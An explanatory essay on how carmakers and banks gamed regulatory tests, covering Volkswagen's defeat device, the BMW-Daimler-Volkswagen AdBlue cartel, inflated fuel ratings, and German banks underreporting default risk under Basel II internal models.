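The spare oxygen in diesel exhaust doesn't hinder selective catalytic reduction, because the reaction uses it. A warm system can remove more than 90 percent of the nitrogen oxides. It works only above about 180°C, and if the car's computer injects too much urea fluid, toxic ammonia escapes from the tailpipe.

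AdBlue therefore eased the conflict between clean exhaust and fuel use, but it created a new one, because the car has to carry the fluid. According to engineering studies, a car needs AdBlue equal to about 3 percent of the diesel it burns. A car that uses 5 litres of diesel per 100 kilometres and covers 20,000 kilometres a year burns 1,000 litres, so it needs about 30 litres of AdBlue a year. Carmakers did not want drivers to refill the tank themselves, because the pumps at filling stations suited trucks, many cars needed a mechanic to reset a warning afterwards, and they feared that the chore would push buyers toward petrol cars. They therefore designed the tank to last until the annual service.

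A maker whose AdBlue tank would run dry before then could fit a larger one, recirculate more exhaust and accept higher fuel use, or inject less AdBlue and let more nitrogen oxides through. Alé-Chilet and colleagues estimate that each extra litre of tank added about €42 to a car's production cost and reduced boot space by 0.91 litres. They found no clear sign that buyers would pay for a bigger tank, though buyers would pay for boot space.

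### A limit for the laboratory

A 2007 European Union regulation limited diesel cars to 180 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre under Euro 5 and 80 under Euro 6, which applied to newly approved models from September 2014. In the preamble, legislators wrote that the new limits should be ambitious "without being obliged to forego the advantages of diesel engines" in fuel consumption, and they left carmakers to reconcile the two goals. In 2009 the EU also set targets for the average carbon dioxide emissions of each maker's new cars, and a car's carbon dioxide emissions depend directly on the fuel it burns.

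Both sets of rules used figures from the same laboratory test, the New European Driving Cycle. A driver ran the car on rollers for just under 20 minutes, covering 11 kilometres at an average of 32.5 kilometres per hour. The test schedule fixed every speed, acceleration and pause to the second. The room had to be between 20 and 30°C.

People had seen the weakness of this arrangement well before 2007. In the 1990s a European Parliament committee wrote in a draft report that "manufacturers will of course design their vehicles to meet the test cycle". Its rapporteur, Bernd Lange, knew that truck makers in the United States had programmed engines to recognise official tests, and he proposed a ban on what American law called defeat devices. The EU adopted one. The rules for Euro 5 and Euro 6 cars defined a defeat device as any design element that senses conditions such as temperature or speed in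 order to adjust the emission controls, and makes them less effective in normal use. The ban had exceptions, notably for devices needed to protect the engine from damage and keep the car safe.

Carmakers thus had to meet a numerical limit in the laboratory. On the road, they had only a general duty to limit emissions effectively and a ban on certain devices. In the litigation Cockerill decided, car owners and manufacturers agreed that the numerical limits did not apply outside the test. Cockerill added that the law did not require carmakers to cut emissions as far as technology allowed.

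### Volkswagen's two modes

Volkswagen programmed its EA189 diesel engine to run in two modes. In Mode 1 the engine recirculated more exhaust than in Mode 2 and emitted significantly less nitrogen oxide. The engine's computer compared readings such as air temperature and the driver's demand for power with the pattern of the official test. On the road, a car that pulled away gently in mild weather might run in Mode 1 for a few seconds, but the computer switched to Mode 2 once the driver accelerated in a way that did not fit the pattern. During the test itself the readings always fitted, so the car stayed in Mode 1 until the end, whereas in Mode 2 it would have failed.

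Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. They wanted to know how Volkswagen was selling clean diesels in the United States when American makers were not. The Environmental Protection Agency issued a notice of violation in September 2015, and Volkswagen admitted installing the software in 11 million vehicles. By July 2026 it had paid more than €32 billion in fines and compensation, mostly in the United States, according to *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak* in the Norwegian magazine Teknisk Ukeblad.

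Volkswagen later argued in an English court that the rules concerned pollution as a whole, so emitting more nitrogen oxides did not make the emission controls less effective if another pollutant, such as hydrocarbons, fell. In effect, the company was claiming the right to decide the tradeoff between pollutants itself. The judge rejected the argument in 2020.

Volkswagen clearly gamed the test, because it improved the laboratory figure with software that had no other use. The case also shows that the hardware could meet the limit, at least for the 20 minutes the test lasted. Running the cars permanently in Mode 1 would have produced more soot and probably used more fuel, and owners would have noticed both.

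Other makers' conduct was harder to classify. When the British transport department tested a range of diesels after the scandal, it found no other software like Volkswagen's, but many cars greatly exceeded the emissions limits on the road. Their computers reduced exhaust recirculation outside a certain temperature range, a practice called a thermal window. The makers said they did this to prevent soot deposits in the cold.

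Carmakers had some reason to worry about engine damage. Renault's earlier diesels had about 6,000 incidents a month involving the recirculation system between 2003 and 2007, and some of its cars caught fire when soot clogged the filter. But German officials found that cars from every maker they examined also exceeded the limits on variants of the laboratory test, such as one that began with a warm engine, which cold weather cannot explain. Several makers later issued software updates that used high recirculation over a much wider range of conditions, without changing the wear and cleaning-cycle factors they had declared to regulators. Lawyers for the car owners took this as a sign that the danger to the engine had been slight.

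### The agreement on AdBlue tanks

Engineers from BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen had met regularly since the 1990s to discuss technology, and by 2006 they were discussing AdBlue tanks. According to press reports on the companies' internal papers, chassis managers wanted small, light, cheap tanks that left room for golf bags. A 2011 internal report warned that Euro 6 would require cars to use 50 percent more AdBlue. Audi, a Volkswagen brand, said in a May 2014 email that higher doses might force the companies to adopt larger, more expensive tanks.

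In July 2021 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, found that the three companies had run an illegal cartel from June 2009 to October 2014. They had agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills. They had also agreed not to clean exhaust beyond the legal minimum, which removed the risk that one would outdo the others. The Commission had never before treated cooperation on technology, without price-fixing or market-sharing, as a cartel. According to Euronews' *EU fines German car makers €875 million for colluding* (2021), Volkswagen paid €502 million and BMW €373 million. Daimler escaped a fine of €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. Before discounts for cooperation, settlement and the novelty of the case, the fines came to about €2.7 billion.

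The Commission said that it had not examined whether the cars met emission standards and that the case was separate from the Volkswagen scandal. BMW emphasized this. In *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, its spokesman Michael Rebstock wrote that the talks were meant to persuade the oil industry to build AdBlue pumps, were not secret, and did not influence BMW's products. He said that BMW had fitted tanks well above the agreed sizes, often two per car, and had paired AdBlue with a trap. He added that the Commission had dropped its most serious charges, including one about software to restrict AdBlue dosing, and had entered "uncharted territory" for competition law.

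Tanks larger than the agreed size could still be too small. Alé-Chilet and colleagues, in a study since accepted by the *Review of Economic Studies*, collected tank sizes for 744 AdBlue models approved for Euro 6 under the old laboratory test. The average tank held 16 litres, but an adequate dose would require roughly 30. The researchers compared the tank sizes with road tests of 84 such models by Emissions Analytics, an independent company. These models emitted three times the limit on average, and nearly three-quarters exceeded it. The tanks in AdBlue-only models from BMW and its two partners would have looked suspiciously small beside adequate ones. That comparison excludes the BMW models that also had traps, so it does not fully rebut the company's defence.

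The Commission treated the agreement as a promise not to do better than the legal minimum. Alé-Chilet and colleagues instead judged compliance by emissions on the road, in line with the purpose of the law, and concluded that the cars fell far short of compliance. Many of the cars they call "noncompliant" by this standard were legal based on their laboratory results.

### Why the companies gained by acting together

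A company that fits a small tank saves money and offers a roomier boot. It gains most when its rivals fit large tanks, because it can then win their customers. On this reasoning, each company should have wanted the others to stay clean, as in the earlier payoff table for two firms, so it is unclear why they would all agree to pollute.

The economists found the explanation in penalties. Let *π* be a company's profit from selling cars and *K* the penalty it expects for polluting, including fines, lawsuits and damage to its name. A company that accepts the agreement must expect to do at least as well as without it:

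*π*(together) − *K*(together) ≥ *π*(no deal) − *K*(no deal)

Without a deal, each company chooses the tank that suits it best given what the others do. Fitting the small tank alone therefore cannot be better:

*π*(no deal) − *K*(no deal) ≥ *π*(alone) − *K*(alone)

Putting the two lines together and rearranging gives:

*K*(alone) − *K*(together) ≥ *π*(alone) − *π*(together)

The right-hand side is positive because a company sells more when its rivals' cars are burdened with large tanks. The left-hand side must therefore be positive too, so each company expected a smaller penalty if all three polluted than if it polluted alone. Any fear of a cartel fine implies an even larger gap between the two penalties, because the companies colluded despite that fear.

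The economists used car sales in seven countries from 2007 to 2018 to estimate how buyers trade price against boot space and other features. They then simulated each company's profits with different tank sizes. They estimated that acting together lowered the three companies' expected penalties by at least €69 million to €345 million, depending on what the companies would have done without the agreement, which nobody observed.

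The economists suggest several ways in which the firms were safer as a group, one being that they shared the blame. If regulators expose one brand, customers can switch to another, but if regulators expose three at once, customers have fewer alternatives. In the simulations, a given loss of reputation cost Volkswagen 43 percent less, BMW 26 percent less and Daimler 22 percent less when all three suffered it than when one suffered it alone.

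Rivals are also the most likely to notice cheating and report it. If Daimler alone had fitted small tanks, it would have gained about €177 million, 47 percent of it from BMW and Volkswagen. By joining in, the two companies lost their reason to complain. A 16-litre tank would also have looked odd to a regulator if every other large diesel had carried 30 litres.

National governments also protected the carmakers. The EU wrote the standards, but each member state enforced them, and carmakers employ about 11 percent of Germany's manufacturing workers. Judge Leventhal had similarly doubted in 1973 that the US government would ever stop a large Detroit company from selling cars. The economists could not measure how much each mechanism contributed, because they had only one cartel to study.

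They estimated the effects on everyone else under two assumptions. Under the milder one, the three companies would otherwise have chosen doses similar to other makers' doses, which were also too low. Under the stronger one, the whole industry would have fitted adequate tanks.

| Effect of the agreement, € billion | Others' doses would have been the norm | All makers would have fitted adequate tanks |
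|---|---|---|
| Profits of the three companies | +0.20 | +0.41 |
| Profits of other carmakers | −0.11 | −0.07 |
| Gain to car buyers | +0.52 | +1.97 |
| Harm to health from nitrogen oxides | −2.18 | −7.89 |
| Net effect | −1.57 | −5.57 |

Buyers gained more than the companies did, which the economists attributed to larger boots and lower production costs, while the exhaust harmed the public. Buyers gained even though the three companies' AdBlue cars sold for 1.4 percent more, on average, than if the whole industry had fitted adequate tanks. The net loss depends heavily on the value placed on health. The economists used an estimate of $78 of damage per kilogram of nitrogen oxides, which leaves out ozone and damage to crops. The gains would outweigh the harm only if that estimate were more than three times too high.

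The companies paid €875 million, which is less than even the smaller estimate of the loss. Given what they stood to gain, the three would have found the scheme worthwhile as long as they expected to pay no more than 7 to 11 percent of the harm they did to others.

Carmakers outside the agreement also fitted small tanks. Their median AdBlue dose was about 2.1 percent of the diesel burned, against 1.5 percent for the three German companies. Those three had sold a few AdBlue models from 2009, while nearly all the others began after Euro 6 took effect, so they could see what the German companies were getting away with. The economists estimate that these followers gained €327 million by following instead of fitting adequate tanks. This order of events suggests a race to the bottom, though the followers may simply have made the same calculation about weak enforcement.

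### Fuel use on paper and on the road

The laboratory test also determined each car's official fuel consumption, and these ratings were distorted for petrol and diesel cars of every make. No European regulation was based on the ratings before 2007. The EU then announced carbon dioxide targets, which it enforced from 2012, and France, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands tied car taxes to the same ratings. If makers had left their ranges unchanged, they would have faced fines averaging €1,250 per vehicle.

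Carmakers could lower the rating by improving the car. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) describes how they could also exploit a loosely written test procedure. Test cars ran without side mirrors, roof racks or optional equipment. Staff taped over the seams in the bodywork and overinflated the tyres. Independent laboratories ran the tests, but carmakers paid them. Much of this was within the rules, unlike Volkswagen's software.

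To measure the result, the two economists obtained records from Travelcard, a Dutch company that issues fuel cards. Drivers swiped the card when they filled up and typed in their odometer reading. The records covered 66 million fill-ups by more than 250,000 drivers between 2004 and 2015. The economists divided fuel bought by distance driven to get each car's real consumption, then compared it with the official rating for that model and year.

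For cars built before 2007, the gap between rated and real fuel consumption was small and fairly steady. It then widened every few years until, for 2014 models, real consumption exceeded the rating by more than 50 percent on average. About 65 percent of the improvement in ratings after the policies began was false. If a car's rating fell by 2 litres per 100 kilometres, for example, its real consumption fell by only about 0.7 litres. Other work by Reynaert attributes part of the industry's response to better technology.

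Most of the drivers had company cars and their employers paid for the fuel, so they had little reason to drive gently. This would make the gap larger than for ordinary motorists, but it would not explain why the gap grew, unless company drivers became steadily more wasteful after 2007. The increase was similar for all makers and coincided with the new rules. The rules applied to every car in the data, so the evidence that policy caused the gap is this timing and similar findings in other European countries and Japan.

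Reynaert and Sallee conclude that buyers benefited overall from false fuel ratings. In their model, one effect of the ratings is that some buyers choose a car they would have rejected had they known its true fuel costs. Their loss is usually modest, because a buyer whom a false rating can sway was already close to choosing the other car. Buyers who would have picked the same car anyway lose nothing from the mistake.

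The other effect is on prices. Without regulation, an overstated efficiency rating lets the maker charge more, so buyers overpay as well as choosing badly. A strict target reverses this price effect. An honest maker has to shift its sales toward efficient models by raising the price of popular cars that use more fuel and discounting efficient ones that are less popular. A maker that games the test can meet the target without doing so, and competition passes much of the saving on to buyers. In simulations based on European sales, this price effect was about ten times as large as the loss from bad choices, over a wide range of assumptions.

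This conclusion concerns only buyers' private interests. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that the missing carbon savings cost $1.2 billion a year from 2010 to 2014, valuing carbon at $40 a ton, and say that gaming a well-set standard harms society overall. In their simulations, a company that gamed the test while its rivals were honest gained roughly three times as much under a strict target as under no target, which would make it hard for honest makers to stay honest.

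### Testing on the road

After the Volkswagen scandal, the EU began testing cars in traffic. Engineers fix a portable emissions measurement system, a set of gas analysers, to the exhaust pipe and drive the car on public roads for 90 to 120 minutes. About a third of the distance must be in towns, a third on rural roads and a third on motorways. The test allows a wider range of temperatures than the laboratory test. The route and the traffic vary, so software has no fixed schedule to recognise.

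The EU began collecting these road results for newly approved models in April 2016 and made the test compulsory for them from September 2017. Cars could exceed the laboratory limit on the road by a set factor, which regulators tightened in stages. Over the same period the EU replaced the old laboratory cycle with a faster one that is twice as long. Carmakers also had to describe their emission-control strategies to the authorities and declare that their cars had no illegal defeat devices.

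The German companies' AdBlue cars approved under the old rules emitted on average 2.8 times the Euro 6 limit on the road. Alé-Chilet and colleagues found that cars approved under the new rules emitted roughly half as much, a drop of 1.35 times the limit. The technology had been available all along, and they conclude that the companies had chosen not to use it fully.

The AdBlue dose, measured from tank size, rose much less, from about 1.6 percent of the diesel burned to 1.8 percent. Most of the improvement probably came from other changes, such as different engine settings or added traps. This is a reason for some caution about using tank size, as the study does, to measure a company's effort. The figures also cannot isolate the effect of road testing, because the new laboratory cycle, the lawsuits and the public anger all arrived at about the same time.

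Road testing polices nitrogen oxides and other pollutants. Official fuel consumption still comes from the laboratory, though from the longer and faster cycle.

### Euro 7 and the courts in 2026

The next standards, Euro 7, took effect for newly approved car models on 29 November 2026 and will cover every new car a year later. According to Euronews' *New cars to comply with European law regulating tyres and brakes* (2026), they focus on particles from brakes and tyres and on how long electric car batteries last, and do not tighten the exhaust rules. *Government confirms Euro 7 for new vehicles* (Salisbury, 2026) reports that Britain will adopt them from 29 November 2027. Carmakers must describe their normal emission-control strategy to the authorities, but they may leave out a special strategy if it does not push the car over the limits while it is active.

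The legal dispute over older diesels continues. About 1.6 million owners in England and Wales have sued many manufacturers, and in July 2026 Cockerill ruled on test cases against Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan. The experts examined 20 sample cars and about 40 alleged defeat devices. The owners argued that a car's emission controls had to work on the road more or less as they did in the test, at any temperature from −15 to 40°C, unless the engine and the driver were both at risk. Some manufacturers replied that reducing nitrogen oxides makes no sense if doing so raises carbon dioxide, and that the law gave them wide discretion to balance the two. Cockerill observed that the owners' reading would make nearly every Euro 5 and Euro 6 diesel unlawful, while the manufacturers' reading came close to letting them do as they liked once a car had passed the test.

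Cockerill adopted a narrow definition. According to the High Court's own summary, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), a defeat device senses the test and has the purpose of making the emission controls work better during it. A strategy that only leaves the controls less effective on the road does not qualify. Most of the allegations failed on this definition. The exceptions were a coolant temperature device in some Mercedes cars, which the company had removed in a 2015 update, and a fuel-injection strategy in some Peugeot-Citroën models. She also found that the Mercedes device had not reduced the effectiveness of the controls, according to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026).

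For cars of that generation, the ruling lets manufacturers decide much of the balance between clean exhaust, fuel use and engine wear on the road. Leigh Day (2026), a law firm acting for owners, says the ruling differs significantly from the law in much of Europe. Cockerill recorded that under a broader definition of a defeat device, she would have found them in the cars of every manufacturer on trial. In July, Mercedes and the owners' lawyers were considering appeals, and the court had scheduled a further trial on remedies and damages for October 2026.

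## Banks that calculate their own capital requirements

Carmakers had to pass a test that someone else had written, but since 2007 many large banks have supplied the crucial measurement themselves. They estimate how likely each borrower is to default, and a formula uses that estimate to set how much capital the bank must hold, with lower estimates producing lower requirements.

Capital here means money that shareholders have put into the bank, plus past profits they have left there. Suppose a bank has lent €100 and funded the loans with €92 of deposits and €8 of capital. If borrowers fail to repay €5, the shareholders lose €5 and the depositors lose nothing. If borrowers fail to repay €10, the bank cannot pay everyone back, and the government often covers the difference. Shareholders keep all the profits in good years and lose at most their €8 in bad ones, so they tend to want less capital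 than the public would choose, and governments therefore set a minimum.

### From flat charges to banks' own estimates

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, writes capital standards that countries adopt as law. Its first standards, the 1988 agreement known as Basel I, sorted assets into a few groups and gave each a risk weight. Cash was weighted at 0 percent, loans secured on homes at 50 percent, and loans to companies at 100 percent. A bank multiplied each asset by its weight, added up the results and had to hold capital worth at least 8 percent of the total. A €10 million loan to any company therefore required €800,000 of capital.

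An inspector could easily check the capital charge, because it depended only on the type of borrower. But the charge was the same for a solid engineering firm and a restaurant chain close to failure. Since the restaurant chain would pay more interest, a bank could raise its profits by lending to weaker companies without adding any capital.

The second agreement, Basel II, published in 2004, was meant to remove this incentive by tying the charge to the risk. Because banks know far more about their borrowers than supervisors do, the Basel Committee decided how safe banks should be and let them measure how risky their loans were. Under the Committee's rules, banks with supervisory approval "may rely on their own internal estimates" when they work out the requirement for a loan. Other banks stayed on a standard approach, which still gave most company loans a weight of 100 percent. Although the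 Committee was supposed to decide how much safety the public got, the banks that measured their own risk had a good deal of influence over it.

Regulators also hoped the change would push banks to model risk better, and they made the new approach slightly cheaper on average to repay banks for the cost of adopting it.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, describe the demanding approval process in Germany, which introduced Basel II in 2007. A bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years. It had to validate the model every year and correct it if the estimates did not match actual defaults. It also had to move whole portfolios to the new approach rather than pick out individual loans, and to move nearly all its portfolios within five years. Of the 1,603 German banks in the study, 45 applied, and they made about half of the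 loans.

A typical model relates past company failures to figures from the companies' accounts, such as debt, profit and sales growth. Banks may add judgments about a firm's management or competitive position. Loan officers can override the result, but if they do so often, the bank may have to revise the model. Many banks run more than 100 such models, with thousands of parameters between them.

### From a default probability to a capital charge

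Banks expect some borrowers to default every year, and they cover the average loss out of interest and provisions. They hold capital for unusually bad years. In *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), the Basel Committee said it had set the requirement so that a bank's losses should exceed its capital only once in a thousand years on average. It chose this cautious level partly to allow for errors in the banks' estimates.

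The formula for the capital *K* on a company loan, as a share of the amount lent, is:

*K* = [*LGD* × *N*( *G*(*PD*) / √(1 − *R*) + √(*R* / (1 − *R*)) × *G*(0.999) ) − *PD* × *LGD*] × (1 + (*M* − 2.5) × *b*) / (1 − 1.5 × *b*)

*PD* is the probability that the borrower defaults within a year. *LGD*, the loss given default, is the share of the loan the bank would then lose, and *M* is the loan's maturity in years. In the simpler version, the bank estimates only *PD*, and the rules fix *LGD* at 45 percent and *M* at 2.5 years. In the advanced version, the bank also estimates the other inputs.

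*G* converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, and *N* converts a position back into a probability. *R* describes how closely a borrower's fortunes follow the economy. It runs from 0.24 for the safest companies to 0.12 for the riskiest, whose failures have more to do with their own troubles:

*R* = 0.12 × *w* + 0.24 × (1 − *w*), where *w* = (1 − e^(−50 × *PD*)) / (1 − e^(−50))

The last part of the formula raises the charge for longer loans, using *b* = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln *PD*)².

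The main step, inside *N*, uses the share of such borrowers that would default in an ordinary year to estimate the share that would default in a one-in-a-thousand year. The table shows a €10 million loan whose borrower has a reported default probability of 0.38 percent, the median in the German data, and the same loan with that probability reported a quarter lower.

| | Reported at 0.38% | Reported at 0.285% |
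|---|---|---|
| *R* | 0.219 | 0.224 |
| Share of such borrowers defaulting in the very bad year | 8.33% | 6.97% |
| Loss in that year, at 45% of each defaulted loan | 3.75% | 3.14% |
| Loss after subtracting the ordinary year's loss | 3.58% | 3.01% |
| Maturity factor | 1.369 | 1.408 |
| Capital, as a share of the loan | 4.89% | 4.24% |
| Capital on €10 million | €489,000 | €424,000 |

Nothing about the borrower has changed, but the requirement is 13 percent lower. Both figures are well below the €800,000 that the flat charge would demand. (Behn and colleagues give 5.19 percent for the loan at 0.38 percent, because Basel II also multiplied the result by 1.06.)

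Underreporting a loan's probability of default lowers a bank's capital requirement most when the loan already looks safe. According to the Basel Committee's *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019), reporting 0.5 percent instead of 1 percent lowers the risk weight from 92 to 70 percent of the loan. Reporting 5 percent instead of 6 percent is a change twice as large, but it lowers the risk weight only from 160 to 150 percent.

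### The same firm at two banks

An ideal test of whether banks reported honestly would compare a bank's estimates of the same borrower's risk when they affect its capital and when they don't. The slow approval process in Germany came close to providing this test. Supervisors could not examine every model at once, so for several years a bank had some loans in approved portfolios, where its estimates determined its capital, and others in portfolios still waiting for approval, where a flat charge applied. It had to report default probabilities for both.

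Behn and colleagues used 2008 to 2012 data from the German central bank's credit register, which covers loans of €1.5 million or more. Even the averages for the 45 banks look odd.

| | Approved portfolios | Portfolios awaiting approval |
|---|---|---|
| Reported probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Loans that actually defaulted within a year | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Risk weight by the Basel II formula | 49% | 59% |
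| Interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Banks reported less risk but suffered more defaults on loans where the estimate affected capital than on loans where it did not. These averages cover different borrowers, however, so the researchers looked at companies that had borrowed from two of these banks at once, with one loan in an approved portfolio and the other in one still awaiting approval. Both banks should have estimated the same probability of default for such a company, because German loan contracts usually provide that a company that defaults on one loan defaults on all of them. Collateral and other loan terms enter the capital formula separately.

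For the same firm in the same year, the reported probability of default was 22 to 29 percent lower when the loan was in an approved portfolio. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for differences between banks in each year and for the size and collateral of the loan. At the median, correcting the gap would raise the capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

The banks also charged higher interest on the approved loans, even to the same firm in the same period. A bank that believed a borrower was safer would be expected to charge less. Behn and colleagues conclude that the banks knew about the risk but did not report it. This is the study's best evidence that the underreporting was conscious, but it is also the least well supported. The register does not record interest rates, so the researchers inferred them from repayment patterns and the companies' accounts, which was possible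 for only about 11,800 of nearly 300,000 observations. A higher rate can also reflect factors other than default risk, such as the bank's bargaining power over a customer.

### €34.7 billion

The comparison between two banks shows only how much lower the estimates were in approved portfolios than in those awaiting approval. To calculate the total capital shortfall, Behn and colleagues sorted the approved loans into four equal groups by reported probability of default and put the actual default rates into the formula.

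| Reported probability of default | Actual defaults as a multiple of reported | Capital per €100 lent, by reported figures | Capital per €100 lent, by actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

The banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of these loans, 76 percent more than the rules required. The loans that looked safest accounted for €24.4 billion of this.

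The total is rough, partly because sorting loans by the bank's own estimate exaggerates the pattern. Any group of unusually low estimates will include many that are low by mistake, so even an honest but imprecise bank would see more defaults than it predicted among its "safest" loans. But it would see fewer than predicted among its riskiest loans, and the German banks underestimated defaults there too.

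The other reason is the recession, since the probabilities are supposed to describe normal conditions. In 2008 the banks reported a default probability of 1.5 percent for their approved loans, and 3.1 percent defaulted. By 2010 the gap was much smaller, with 2.0 percent reported and 2.3 percent defaulting. The difference between approved portfolios and those awaiting approval was steadier over the five years, so the same-firm comparison is a better guide to the rule's effect than the €34.7 billion figure.

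In 2013 the European Central Bank reviewed 25 German banks, whose loans make up most of the study's data, and made them set aside about €3 billion more for losses on company loans. Banks with a larger share of approved loans tended to need larger corrections, though the correlation was modest (0.33).

### Who underreported most

If banks were lowering their estimates to save capital, the gaps should be largest where the saving was largest. Under the formula, a lower estimate saves the most capital on safe-looking firms, and the gap was widest for those firms. Banks with thin capital have the most to gain from a lower requirement, and they reported lower probabilities than better capitalised banks did for the same firm in the same period. In the best capitalised quarter of the sample, the underestimation disappeared and even reversed. Banks that depended heavily on lending for their income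 also reported lower figures than banks with large investment banking arms.

These tests compare approved loans with one another, so they do not depend on which portfolios the supervisors approved first. In one contrary result, the larger of the 45 banks underreported default probabilities less than the smaller ones, perhaps because they had easier ways to save capital, such as estimating a low loss given default.

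The banks do not seem to have altered old records. When a portfolio won approval, the probabilities of its existing loans did not change significantly, and a supervisor would have noticed a sudden drop. But the 2009 shortfall was about 0.8 percentage points larger for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it, and the difference rose to about one point in 2010. Loans in the waiting portfolios showed no such difference. Behn and colleagues suggest that staff had less reason to record unfavourable impressions of a borrower, such as doubts about its managers, once those impressions raised the bank's capital requirement. The approved model could then produce figures that were too low even if nobody changed it.

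Because capital costs money, a lower requirement made lending cheaper for the approved banks, and their lending grew by about 9 percent relative to banks on the standard approach. Among the approved banks, loans in approved portfolios grew by about 8 percent more than loans in portfolios still awaiting approval. Small banks could not follow, because a modelling department costs roughly the same for a small loan book as for a large one. A reform meant to make banking safer thus helped the largest banks, whose failure governments fear most, take business from smaller rivals. The extra interest the approved banks earned did not necessarily build up their capital, as they paid out 40 percent of their profits to shareholders over the period.

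### Better measurement, safer loans or honest error

Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, followed 115 banks in 21 countries from 2004 to 2010, all of which eventually won approval to use their own models. They had no data on individual loans, so they used each bank's risk-weighted assets as a share of its total assets, which averaged about 51 percent. After approval, the share fell by 2.9 percentage points, which raised the average bank's reported capital ratio from 10.6 to 11.2 percent with no new capital.

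Such a fall need not be a problem. Basel I's categories were crude, so measuring a good loan's risk more accurately should lower its capital charge. Banks might also have moved into safer assets, as the rule encouraged. Or their models might have underestimated risk by honest mistake, as most financial models did before 2008. Mariathasan and Merrouche set out to distinguish these explanations from deliberate manipulation.

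Their check for safer assets was inconclusive. Only a few banks published a breakdown of their loans, which cut the sample to 148 observations. In that sample, the fall after approval was no longer statistically significant unless the researchers dropped their controls for the year. The German comparison handles this objection much better because it compares loans to the same borrower.

Better measurement is a poor explanation for the risk that banks reported before they failed or were rescued. Reported risk rose at banks without approved models, as one would expect, but fell at weakly capitalised banks with approved models. Better measurement also cannot explain why more loans defaulted in Germany than the banks had predicted.

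Honest error is harder to rule out. Mariathasan and Merrouche found that reported risk fell less after approval in countries with strong external auditing, and more where supervisors had many approved banks to watch. Strong auditing includes, for example, a legal duty for auditors to report misconduct. They argue that honest errors would not depend on oversight, but a good auditor can catch honest errors too, so this evidence is weaker than they suggest. Their finding that the fall was concentrated in weakly capitalised banks is more persuasive, and it agrees with the German results. Their main definition of weak capital covered most banks in the sample, but the pattern held when they set the cutoff at the average.

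Honest error can also take the form of what auction theorists call the winner's curse. Suppose five banks estimate a company's risk and all make random mistakes. The bank with the lowest estimate can offer the best terms, so it is likely to win the business, and the register then records only its estimate. New loans would carry estimates that were too low even if no bank had deliberately lowered its figures. The winner's curse is at least as good an explanation as deliberate underreporting for why the problem lay in new loans. It might also explain part of the difference between strong and weak banks, since a bank short of capital would compete hardest for the loans its own model rated as safe. It does not explain why the banks charged these borrowers more.

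Behn and colleagues allow that some of the adjustment was unconscious, and they do not accuse the banks of fraud. They say the result for the banking system is the same either way. Much of this looks like gaming, but the evidence that it was deliberate comes mainly from those reconstructed interest rates.

Supervisors missed the problem partly because they examined hundreds of models one at a time and did not see the interest rates on the loans. Defaults among good borrowers are also so rare that a single bank's record proves little. For example, a bank might report a default rate of 0.06 percent, the average in the safest German group, on 200 loans whose true rate is 0.53 percent. At least one of the 200 borrowers would default in about one year out of nine at the reported rate, compared with about two years out of three at the true rate, which is almost ten times higher. A supervisor who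 sees one default in a year learns very little and may need many years of records to be sure. The underestimation became obvious only when the researchers pooled data from 45 banks.

### What the models did well

The approved models did better than those awaiting approval at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who would not. This is partly because banks had to begin with their best models, but a flat charge does not distinguish between borrowers at all. The banks' models ranked companies by risk roughly correctly but underestimated their probabilities of default overall. Lending also moved toward companies with low reported probabilities, as regulators had intended, although these were the companies whose risk the banks understated most.

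It is unknown whether borrowers and the public gained on balance, because Behn and colleagues did not weigh the additional credit, or a possibly better allocation of it, against the thinner cushion of capital. They doubt that models written by supervisors would solve the problem, because banks would adapt to those as well. To test whether rigid rules had made the models fail, they compared the simple version of the approach with the advanced one, in which banks estimate more of the inputs. The advanced version had lower risk weights and higher losses, so the extra freedom did not help, although the figures for this comparison are averages without the controls used elsewhere in the study.

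A bank that can overstate the value of its assets can look well capitalised under any rule, even a simple one. Basel III, the agreement that followed the financial crisis, added a limit on total borrowing that ignores risk weights. Mariathasan and Merrouche welcome this limit, but they also cite Harry Huizinga and Luc Laeven, who found that banks overvalued property-related assets during the crisis.

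### Trading models

Banks also use models to set the capital for their trading desks, and supervisors can check these models far sooner. A bank reports a figure that its trading losses should exceed on only one day in a hundred. Supervisors can compare this figure with the result of each trading day, and under Basel rules a bank whose losses exceed it too often has to hold more capital.

In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (2017), Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng found that when a bank's capital fell, its trading losses exceeded its self-reported figure more often in the following quarter. The effect was larger at banks with big trading operations and when the whole financial system was under stress, so the reports became least reliable when supervisors needed them most. The authors also found further evidence for this at a point where Basel's penalty schedule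 abruptly changes how much a bank gains by underreporting.

This makes it hard to attribute the German results to slow feedback alone. Daily checks reveal underreporting sooner, but the penalty comes after the bank has benefited from the lower requirement, and a bank short of capital may accept that tradeoff.

### The output floor

The Basel Committee did not fully trust the models even in 2004. Basel II included a temporary floor on each bank's capital requirement, set at 95 percent of the requirement under the 1988 rules in the first year, 90 percent in the second and 80 percent in the third. In 2017 the Committee agreed to a permanent floor as part of the final Basel III reforms.

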